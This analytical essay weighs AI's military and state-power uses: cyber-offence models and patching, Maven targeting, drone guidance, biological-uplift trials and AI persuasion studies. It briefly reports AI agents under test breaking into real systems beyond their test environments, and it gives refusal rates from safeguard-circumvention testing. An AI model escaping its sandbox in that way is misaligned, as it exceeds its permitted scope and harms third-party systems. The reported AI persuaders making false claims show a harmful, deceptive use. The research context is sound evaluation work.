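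The developer gave its own model this rating under its own rules. The company had some incentive to avoid the rating, which delayed the product and restricted its sale, but a reputation for frightening ability can also attract customers. The examples in the announcement concern browsers and an operating system, so outsiders cannot judge from them whether Astra can do the same to "many" critical systems, as the definition requires. In 2026, AI agents under test reached and compromised real computer systems outside their test environments, which makes it harder to dismiss such results as products of test conditions.

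OpenAI said it would at first limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitoring may catch some of the rest, but a determined intelligence service can keep trying.

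### The comparison with fuzzing

Sayash Kapoor argues that the alarm over these results resembles earlier alarm over fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and detects crashes, which often point to a vulnerability. When researchers began using fuzzers on a large scale, some people feared that attackers would find flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Attackers did use fuzzers, but the tools ended up mainly helping defenders, who now run them routinely on the software that everyone shares.

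Carlini and colleagues make the same comparison and also expect defenders to gain more from AI in the long run. One good reason to expect this is that a developer can search new code for flaws before releasing it, when no attacker can reach it. Another is that each patch removes a flaw for every attacker at once, including any who had been keeping it secret. If a developer has already searched a program with the best available model and fixed the flaws it found, an attacker with the same model will find much less.

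Mozilla and curl both provide some support for this. According to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), Mozilla plans to have AI check each change to Firefox as programmers make it, and Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". The disappointing result at curl is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that a careful team can find and fix most of the flaws that current models can detect. But a better model may find another batch, as Mythos did in software that fuzzers had tested for years.

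The comparison also covers only part of what AI does for an attacker. A fuzzer only reports crashes, while models can write the exploit, move through the network and sort the stolen files. Sulmeyer told ChinaTalk that AI probably helps at all five stages of an attack, perhaps most with staying hidden. Repairing vulnerabilities does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

Carlini and colleagues say that defenders will gain "eventually" but that the period before then "may be tumultuous". They think attackers could benefit more in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly. Who gets a model first and how quickly they act therefore matter a great deal, as Danzig's idea of a perishable advantage implies.

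### How quickly people patch

Defenders got Mythos first, and they have found flaws much faster than they have repaired them. In Glasswing's first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Most partners found hundreds each, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress now depends on how quickly people can check, report and patch the flaws, rather than on finding them.

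The public figures cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in this software and rated 6,202 of them serious, according to Anthropic. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, that the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. By September the total had risen to 26,153, according to the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had reported about 2,500 of those and listed 202 as fixed. The share of reported flaws with a known fix had therefore risen from about 6 percent to about 8 percent in four months.

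These numbers probably make the situation look worse than it is. Most of the findings are still unconfirmed, because people have to check each one before Anthropic reports it. The list also seems to leave out most fixes that companies make to their own products, since Mozilla fixed more flaws in one Firefox release than the list shows for five months. The list may also be out of date. In June VulnCheck pointed out that it had shown 27 fixes for nearly three weeks, while Anthropic was claiming that 88 security advisories had appeared. Schneier suspects that something is wrong with the data and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust it without releasing details.

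Mozilla could put more than 100 people to work on its backlog, but an open-source project that two volunteers run in the evenings can't do that, even if thousands of companies depend on its code.

After somebody writes a patch, users still have to install it. By convention, researchers publish a vulnerability 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. Anthropic follows this practice to give people time to update. A hospital that takes six months to install a patch would remain exposed for about four and a half months after the details came out. AI makes that period more dangerous, because Mythos can also write exploits for flaws that are already public.

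Some systems take much longer than six months to patch. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that equipment in critical infrastructure may run for months or years without a break, so operators can't stop it every week for an update. Sulmeyer added that some companies no longer support software that people still use, and that the programmers who wrote it have left. In *Anthropic Mythos*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank expects water utilities, regional hospitals and small-town electricity suppliers to stay unpatched for years.

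Obscurity may offer some protection. The Cloud Security Alliance says Mythos is strongest on widely used open-source code and weakest on old, custom-built and industrial systems, which are often the slowest to patch. It cites the model's early failure on Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against reading much into that failure because Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the industrial part. The newer version got through both parts. David Lie and Bruce Schneier have argued that attackers who know a particular industry well could supply the expertise the model lacks.

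Blank goes too far in quantifying the danger. He writes that a response adequate today will be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two, which assumes that attackers' advantage doubles every four months. Estimates like AISI's show the length of tasks that models can complete doubling about that often, but a model that can complete tasks twice as long won't necessarily do twice the damage. AISI says its results don't show how these abilities carry over to defended networks.

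His broader point about how fast institutions move is easier to accept. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence, which may take five years.

There is much less evidence of actual damage than of flaws. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, counted 89 percent more AI-enabled operations by attackers than a year earlier, and 38 percent more China-linked intrusions in 2025, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Scaling Intelligence*. Neither figure measures losses. Some of the first increase may reflect hackers using AI for work they already did. The second covers a period before Mythos and doesn't show that AI was the cause.

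Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking as an early version of Mythos, and no catastrophe followed. The lack of a catastrophe is decent evidence against predictions of immediate chaos but weak evidence about spying, because successful spies stay undetected for as long as they can.

### What this means for the power of states

AI's clearest value to a state is in espionage. In the 2025 campaign, a state-linked group used AI to do more spying with less labour, and later models are much better at building exploits. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a government with something like Mythos would probably use it to collect intelligence and to place hidden access in networks it might want to disrupt later. He calls this "shaping" and compares it to stealing a card or stacking the deck, whereas "signalling" means showing strength to change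 how an opponent plays its hand. He thinks Mythos makes shaping easier but does not make cyber operations much better for signalling, because a government that revealed its capabilities would prompt rivals to look for the flaws it was using.

AI is a problem for the kind of deterrence that Danzig described to ChinaTalk, which relies on exploits hidden in an opponent's software. The opponent has to know about a threat to fear it, but once it knows, it can start searching, and AI now makes the search quicker. A government might get around this by revealing one exploit and implying that it has more, but it would give up an exploit each time it needed to make the threat credible.

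There is much less evidence that AI would make cyber attacks decisive in war. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, ranks cyber operations low among the things that have determined battlefield progress in Ukraine. Sulmeyer noted that Russia opened its 2022 invasion with an attack on the satellite company Viasat but did not build on it. But he thought Mythos could give Ukraine an advantage if Russia had nothing similar.

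Earlier automated attacks also have a mixed record. NotPetya, which Russia released in 2017, probably caused more than $10 billion in damage. But Russia's automated attack on Ukraine's power supply in 2016 cut the electricity for only about an hour, and North Korea may not have meant to launch its WannaCry attack when it spread in 2017. Automation made some of these attacks very large, but not predictable enough to build a war plan around. Sulmeyer thinks AI may improve the final effect of an attack less than any other stage.

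Better defence can also reduce a state's power. Intelligence agencies rely on unpatched flaws, and Blank expects them to lose access to some of their sources as companies patch what AI finds. He claims that governments were already using some of the flaws Mythos uncovered, though he gives no examples. If he is right, an agency that had spent years collecting zero-days could lose much of its stock within months, and the agencies that could replace theirs fastest would gain an advantage over the others.

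The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. Buchanan describes Glasswing as one of the first attempts by a private company to manage the same choice. For part of 2026, a company decided who could be first to repair software with a tool that few if any governments could match. Buchanan said in the interview that he did not know whether the American government had access to the tool.

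A state can gain from this without AGI, but how much depends on whom it wants to attack. Criminals can pick any victim who has failed to patch, while a government preparing for war usually wants to get into particular networks, such as an air-defence command or a naval supply system, whose owners know they are targets and watch for intruders. Public tests have not yet covered attacks on networks defended in this way. AISI is building simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time, and results on those will be better evidence about state power than another perfect score on an undefended network.

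## AI in war and intelligence

Outside cyber operations, armed forces have used AI in combat for years. American software was identifying vehicles in Syria in 2019. Ukrainian drones can steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack, and in 2026 American staff used AI to find targets and manage supplies in the war with Iran. None of these systems is close to AGI, so they are direct evidence of what armed forces gain from AI without AGI. But most accounts of these systems come from people who built, bought or sold them.

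### Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

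Computer-vision models label objects in images and draw boxes around possible targets, which saves analysts a lot of time. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company collected in a single day.

Analysts still need to check the boxes that the model draws. Suppose cameras pass over 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. A model that finds 60 of the launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers will draw 159 boxes, 99 of them around harmless vehicles. Checking 159 boxes instead of 10,000 vehicles saves an analyst most of a day's work, but approving every box would send missiles at more harmless vehicles than launchers. In early tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts in the army's 18th Airborne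 Corps, and it did worse outside deserts. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figures.

### One targeting cycle

The table shows how the process would handle a satellite photograph of a truck that might be carrying a missile launcher. It draws on CSIS's description of Pentagon demonstrations and on *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system.

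| Step | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Draws a box around the truck | Whether it deserves a closer look |
| Identify and locate | Shows what other sensors have recorded at the same place | Whether it really is a launcher |
| Select | Shows friendly forces and civilians nearby, and passes the request up the chain of command | Whether it is a lawful target, and how urgent |
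| Match a weapon | Ranks aircraft and guns by time to strike, distance and fuel | Which one to use |
| Strike | Sends the order to the unit | Whether to fire |
| Assess | Brings up new images and stores the report | Whether the strike worked |

People make every decision in the right-hand column, but the software influences those decisions because it selects what they see. An analyst may never look at a launcher that the model missed, and a tired officer may simply choose the aircraft at the top of the list.

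The 18th Airborne Corps practised this cycle in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. The comparison is between an exercise and a real war, and she doesn't publish the measure of performance behind it. Computers and communications also improved greatly in the 20 years between the two.

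AI may account for less than half of Maven's saving. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If so, software that cut gathering time by nine tenths would make the work almost eight times faster, even if it used no AI. Armed forces that can't afford Maven could get part of its benefit by making their existing databases work together. Horowitz and Kahn recommend something similar for the rest of government.

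### How carefully people check

Army leaders want units to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to identify a tank on an open road, but it is very little time to work out whether the men standing beside a pickup truck are soldiers.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American special forces raid in October 2019 on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. During the raid, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.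 Maven had correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside, and the commander had to decide in the middle of a raid.

Reports from Gaza raised the same problem on a much larger scale. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted six unnamed intelligence officers on a system called Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The magazine also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases, which would be as many as 3,700 people. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because busy officers may rush the checks that the rules require.

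### Drones in Ukraine

The most common Ukrainian-built drones are small first-person-view aircraft, which a pilot steers using video from a nose camera. Many carry a bomb and crash into the target. Russian forces protect valuable vehicles by jamming radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot often loses control just before impact.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, explains how AI helps drones get around jamming. One Ukrainian company sells a drone module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100. The pilot flies toward the target area, finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. The software then tracks the truck and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because the pilot has already chosen the target, the software only has to keep it in view.

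CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises drones' success rate from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would cut the average number of drones a unit needs per hit from between six and seven to between one and two. Soldiers can also learn to use the guidance in a day or less, which helps an army short of people.

These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, not from flight records or a controlled trial. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on them, but units may have used the new modules on easier targets. CSIS also describes a three- to fourfold improvement, but the midpoints of its ranges imply a fivefold one. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time, so they would gain much less. A strike counts as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so it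 may damage a tank without destroying it.

AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones that year, of which 10,000, or about 0.5 percent, were AI-enhanced. The share has probably grown since. Schmidt (2025) and a co-author make the much-quoted claim that drones account for 90 percent of destroyed Russian armoured vehicles and 80 percent of Russian casualties. That claim covers all drones, most of which people flew by hand, so it is good evidence that cheap drones matter but much weaker evidence that AI does. Schmidt also discloses that he invests in companies that supply drones.

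Even the more sophisticated operations have relied heavily on people. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone can fly parts of its route by itself, but its final approach is mainly manual, and one operator described receiving a plan of 15 to 20 pages before each mission. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with no infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones that people steered remotely.

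Any advantage may also be short-lived. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) noted that both sides in Ukraine devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks. Ukrainian companies encrypt their guidance software to make it harder to copy from a captured drone, and they retrain their models as Russian forces change their camouflage and decoys.

### Intelligence and staff work

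*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that American officials say they use the Maven software to process about 6 million pages of text a day. If an analyst can read 500 pages a day, reading that much would take 12,000 analysts. Nobody would have hired that many, so without the software most of those pages would have gone unread. The benefit is whatever Maven finds in the pages people would have skipped, and officials haven't disclosed what that is.

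AI's usefulness is easier to judge in staff work. US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo for the rest of the armed forces. Its chief data and AI officer said that specialists on its operations floor built about 33 AI tools in the first two weeks of the Iran war (The Vanguard USA, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*). One tool picked out State Department cables about access to bases and airspace. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements for the commander, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours.

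About half of the 33 tools were still in use when the official spoke in the autumn, which is quite good for prototypes that the specialists were expected to produce within 24 hours. But this is one official's account, and nobody has independently verified the number of tools or the time saved. A 15-second summary also saves less time if an officer has to spend an hour checking it.

### Language models in the operations of 2026

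CSIS notes that, according to news reports, American forces used Anthropic's Claude in two operations in 2026. They reportedly used it through Maven in the war in Iran, and through a Palantir system that the reports don't name in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's former president.

These reports don't establish what Claude did. Palantir's documents describe assistants that answer questions about uploaded files and help staff build their own tools, and its demonstrations show an assistant suggesting courses of action. An officer might have used Claude to summarise a weather report or to compare ways of attacking an air-defence site, and both would count as "used in the operation". Nothing public shows that Claude chose a target or that either operation would have gone differently without it. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said language models made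 targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS cites no measurements for either figure.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how an armed force can lose access to a model. Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude, keeping its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and couldn't easily switch, because adapting a model to classified networks takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for those networks.

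### What American officials concluded

In its March 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, "marking a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". It called China the most capable competitor and said China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The agencies based these judgments on existing uses and on likely ones, such as weapons design and more autonomous vehicles, and their section on AI does not mention AGI. Elsewhere in the assessment, they wrote that the fundamental principles of warfare had not changed. Both statements can be true if AI changes how quickly armies find each other but they still need ammunition, soldiers and a plan.

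The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, had gone further on 9 January, when Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first" and setting up seven projects to lead the way. One will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also told officials to include "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts within 180 days, the demand that Anthropic refused.

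Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model that doesn't quite do what its users intend is better than one that arrives late. This may be true of a tool that schedules cargo flights, where a mistake causes a delay of a few hours, but the claim is harder to defend for a tool that proposes targets. The memorandum calls for measuring "mission impact" as well as usage. But it also puts at risk the budgets of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, which gives commanders a reason to use AI whether or not it helps.

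### How quickly armed forces absorb AI

The Cipher Brief cites estimates that Chinese open-weight models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. It calls the American lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Maven's history supports this. The project began in 2017, but the Pentagon did not order that the Maven Smart System become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget until March 2026. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Michael himself has stressed that the Pentagon has historically under-deployed AI.

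Many military AI systems need a network connection, which an enemy will try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so troops can't build them into weapons or sensors. The army has an early-stage project to make AI work without reliable communications. Ukraine's drone makers avoided this problem by putting small models on the drones.

Recent adoption has been much faster. Maven grew from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The department's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models, has had 1.7 million users since December 2025,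 according to *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026). That is more than half of the department's roughly three million people, although the count includes anyone who logged in once. The same article warns that as millions of people grow comfortable using chatbots, some will eventually enter secret information.

Both sides have good evidence because they are describing different kinds of adoption. Transportation Command could build a tool in a day because Maven already held the data on aircraft and cargo, and the people already had accounts and permission to use it. Creating those conditions took most of a decade. An armed force that has done this work can use a better model soon after it appears, while one that hasn't will gain little from getting the model early. (Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict this.)

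Differences in how quickly militaries adopt AI models can easily outweigh a lead of a few months in developing them. If American companies were three months ahead, but the American military took a year to deploy a new model and China's took six months, Chinese units would be using a comparable model three months before American ones. If Hegseth achieved his 30-day target and China still needed six months, American units would be using it eight months before Chinese ones.

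*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) takes the opposite view, that military predominance now comes from having the best models. Elbaum worries about distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a better one's answers, because it lets Chinese firms catch up without matching American spending. He wants the Pentagon to get exclusive access to important new models before their public release. But he accepts that access is useful only if the armed forces integrate, test and deploy the models, so early access would help little if those steps took a year.

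His argument also applies mainly to language models, and much military AI is narrow. Ukrainian engineers often start from free software and train small models on small sets of images, so that the models will run on cheap chips. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described ten military and intelligence AI projects. According to a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), the military's top priority was automatic target recognition. Spotting incoming drones from an armoured vehicle doesn't require a model that can write essays or prove theorems. A better general model would probably help with staff planning, though.

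### Faster operations and changed outcomes

CSIS says that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. Terrill reports that officials claimed more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. If both figures are roughly right, the pace fell by about two thirds after the first day. A likely reason is that planners had prepared many of the opening targets in advance, since the software presumably didn't slow down. If so, the first-day figure reflects that preparation and the number of aircraft available, as well as Maven.

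Speed matters most against targets that move. If a missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes, a force that needs an hour to approve a strike will never hit it, while one that needs 15 minutes often will. The same improvement changes very little against a bridge. Faster targeting can also exhaust a force's weapons sooner. A military with 3,000 missiles that fires one at each target will run out in 30 days if it strikes 100 targets a day, and in three days if it strikes 1,000. The U.S. Intelligence Community says that no country can keep replacing its most advanced weapons through a long, intense war. A commander with ten times as many targets therefore needs to choose better among them, or have weapons produced as fast as they are used.

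Supporters also claim that AI makes attacks more precise and so spares civilians. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia (Shabibi, 2026). It found that civilian harm rose after the technology arrived and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because the United States may also have carried out more strikes or attacked in more crowded places. But the findings don't support the claim of greater precision in one of the first places where American forces used the technology.

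Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, says that companies win government favours by promising "unsubstantiated technologies". She argues that talk of an arms race with China helps them avoid scrutiny of military products. Many of the numbers in this field do come from interested parties. CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents for its account of Maven, drone makers were among the sources for the Ukrainian hit rates, and the officials who praise Maven have to justify their spending on it.

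Ukrainian pilots have less reason to exaggerate how well AI guidance works, because a module that fails can get them killed. Their reports, along with Ukraine's decision to order 10,000 AI-enhanced drones during the war, are fairly good evidence that AI guidance helps small units hit their targets. There is good evidence about how quickly staff work with Maven, but the evidence about what that speed achieves is poor. The Pentagon could improve it by comparing similar units with and without the system and publishing how many targets they hit, how many weapons they used and how many civilians they killed.

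## Biological weapons and persuasion

Lists of the dangers AI already poses usually include mass persuasion and help with biological weapons. Neither depends on AGI, and researchers have run large randomised experiments on both. Models that do well on written biology tests gave beginners little measurable help in a laboratory. Models have beaten champion debaters at persuasion, but nobody has shown that they changed the result of an election.

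### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together simulated the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

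Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, respectively. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would have required roughly 250 people in each group.

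After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models making success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI is unhelpful, but it is good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 model would have made a typical beginner five or ten times as likely to succeed.

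The AI group also got further than the internet group at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI helped modestly. But both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It also measured an average, mostly among undergraduates, but a government worries more about the most capable and determined user. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

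### Why the models didn't help more

The effect was much larger when all the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the best results the models could produce.

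A common explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, know-how that is gained through practice and hard to write down. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think this is only part of the answer. They reread the notebooks and AI conversations from one of the trial's tasks, in which participants had to choose materials before starting any hands-on work. Many people in the AI group who requested the right materials had also requested others and then used the wrong ones, and the models had often given bad advice. In the original analysis, a lack of manual skill had looked like the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 people who requested the right materials finished the task. But only 29 people were using a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate at the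 hands-on stage could have been as high as 12 in 29 (41 percent) rather than 12 in 56 (21 percent).

A better model can give better advice, but it can't supply the manual skill that lab work requires. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. A new trial would probably find a larger effect, though the people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the lab work even with the right ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

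Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is weak protection in any case, because people can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks or months, though learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They also note that American students earned about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. If they are right, beginners may be the wrong people to test, since a trained biologist who lacks a specialist's judgement might gain more from a model. The trial included no such biologists.

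Automation could eventually take over some of the manual work too. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents plan and run experiments from ordinary written requests. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with equipment failures. He adds that the scientists have not shown that novices could use it for dangerous work.

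### A developer's own thresholds

AI companies have to decide how dangerous their models are without waiting for an eight-week trial. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It treats its strongest models as having reached the lower one but not the higher one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from a test in which Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model. In the biology scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often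 overestimated how original its ideas were. These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time on reading and analysis, but they don't show that the experts' plans would work.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also revised the CB-2 threshold a few months earlier. These decisions are therefore better read as informed judgements than as measurements, and a government that relied on them would be trusting the company's good faith.

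Some of the people testing these limits are scientists rather than beginners. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Because it says "could", that description would also fit much legitimate research on diseases.

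### Debaters and fundraisers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, exchanged text messages about it for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

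The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than the coached debaters did.

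The AI won largely because it could supply more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The experiment's rules probably increased the AI's advantage somewhat, because the debaters could not paste in prepared text, whereas a real campaign could give its volunteers ready-made answers.

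In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among respondents from the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading may not matter to a campaign in the week before an election, but a foreign government hoping to turn a population against an alliance would have to keep the conversations going.

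### From a conversation to an election

A biological attack might need only a few skilled users, but a campaign to swing an election has to reach many voters. Those voters have to read the message and reply, change how they plan to vote and not just their view of a policy, and stay persuaded until polling day. The campaign also has to shift more votes than the other side does with the same tools.

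In the 2026 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, few voters who were texted by an AI assistant went on to have a conversation with it. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used the assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the group messaged more than a million voters and had just over 10,000 conversations, about one for every hundred people. Another firm, quoted in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, gave a similar rate, with 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts.

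If each one-point shift in opinion in the British experiments were worth one vote per hundred conversations, which is a generous assumption, a 13-point shift would have won the Wisconsin assistant about 1,300 votes. Preferences between well-known candidates seem harder to change. In a study described by Scientific American, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved Americans by only a couple of points, though the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. With a two-point shift, the assistant would have won about 200 votes. Taylor won by a large margin, so neither number of votes would have changed the result.

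Simply sending the texts might matter more than the conversations. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes research on the 2018 midterms in which text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 extra voters per million people, though some of them might vote for the sender's opponent. AI could still make a difference in a very close race, or if many people asked chatbots for advice on their own. But in an experiment on California's 2024 ballot measures, Ash, Galletta and Opocher found that a chatbot designed to inform voters left them better informed without clearly affecting turnout or how they voted. This is only indirect evidence about a chatbot designed to persuade.

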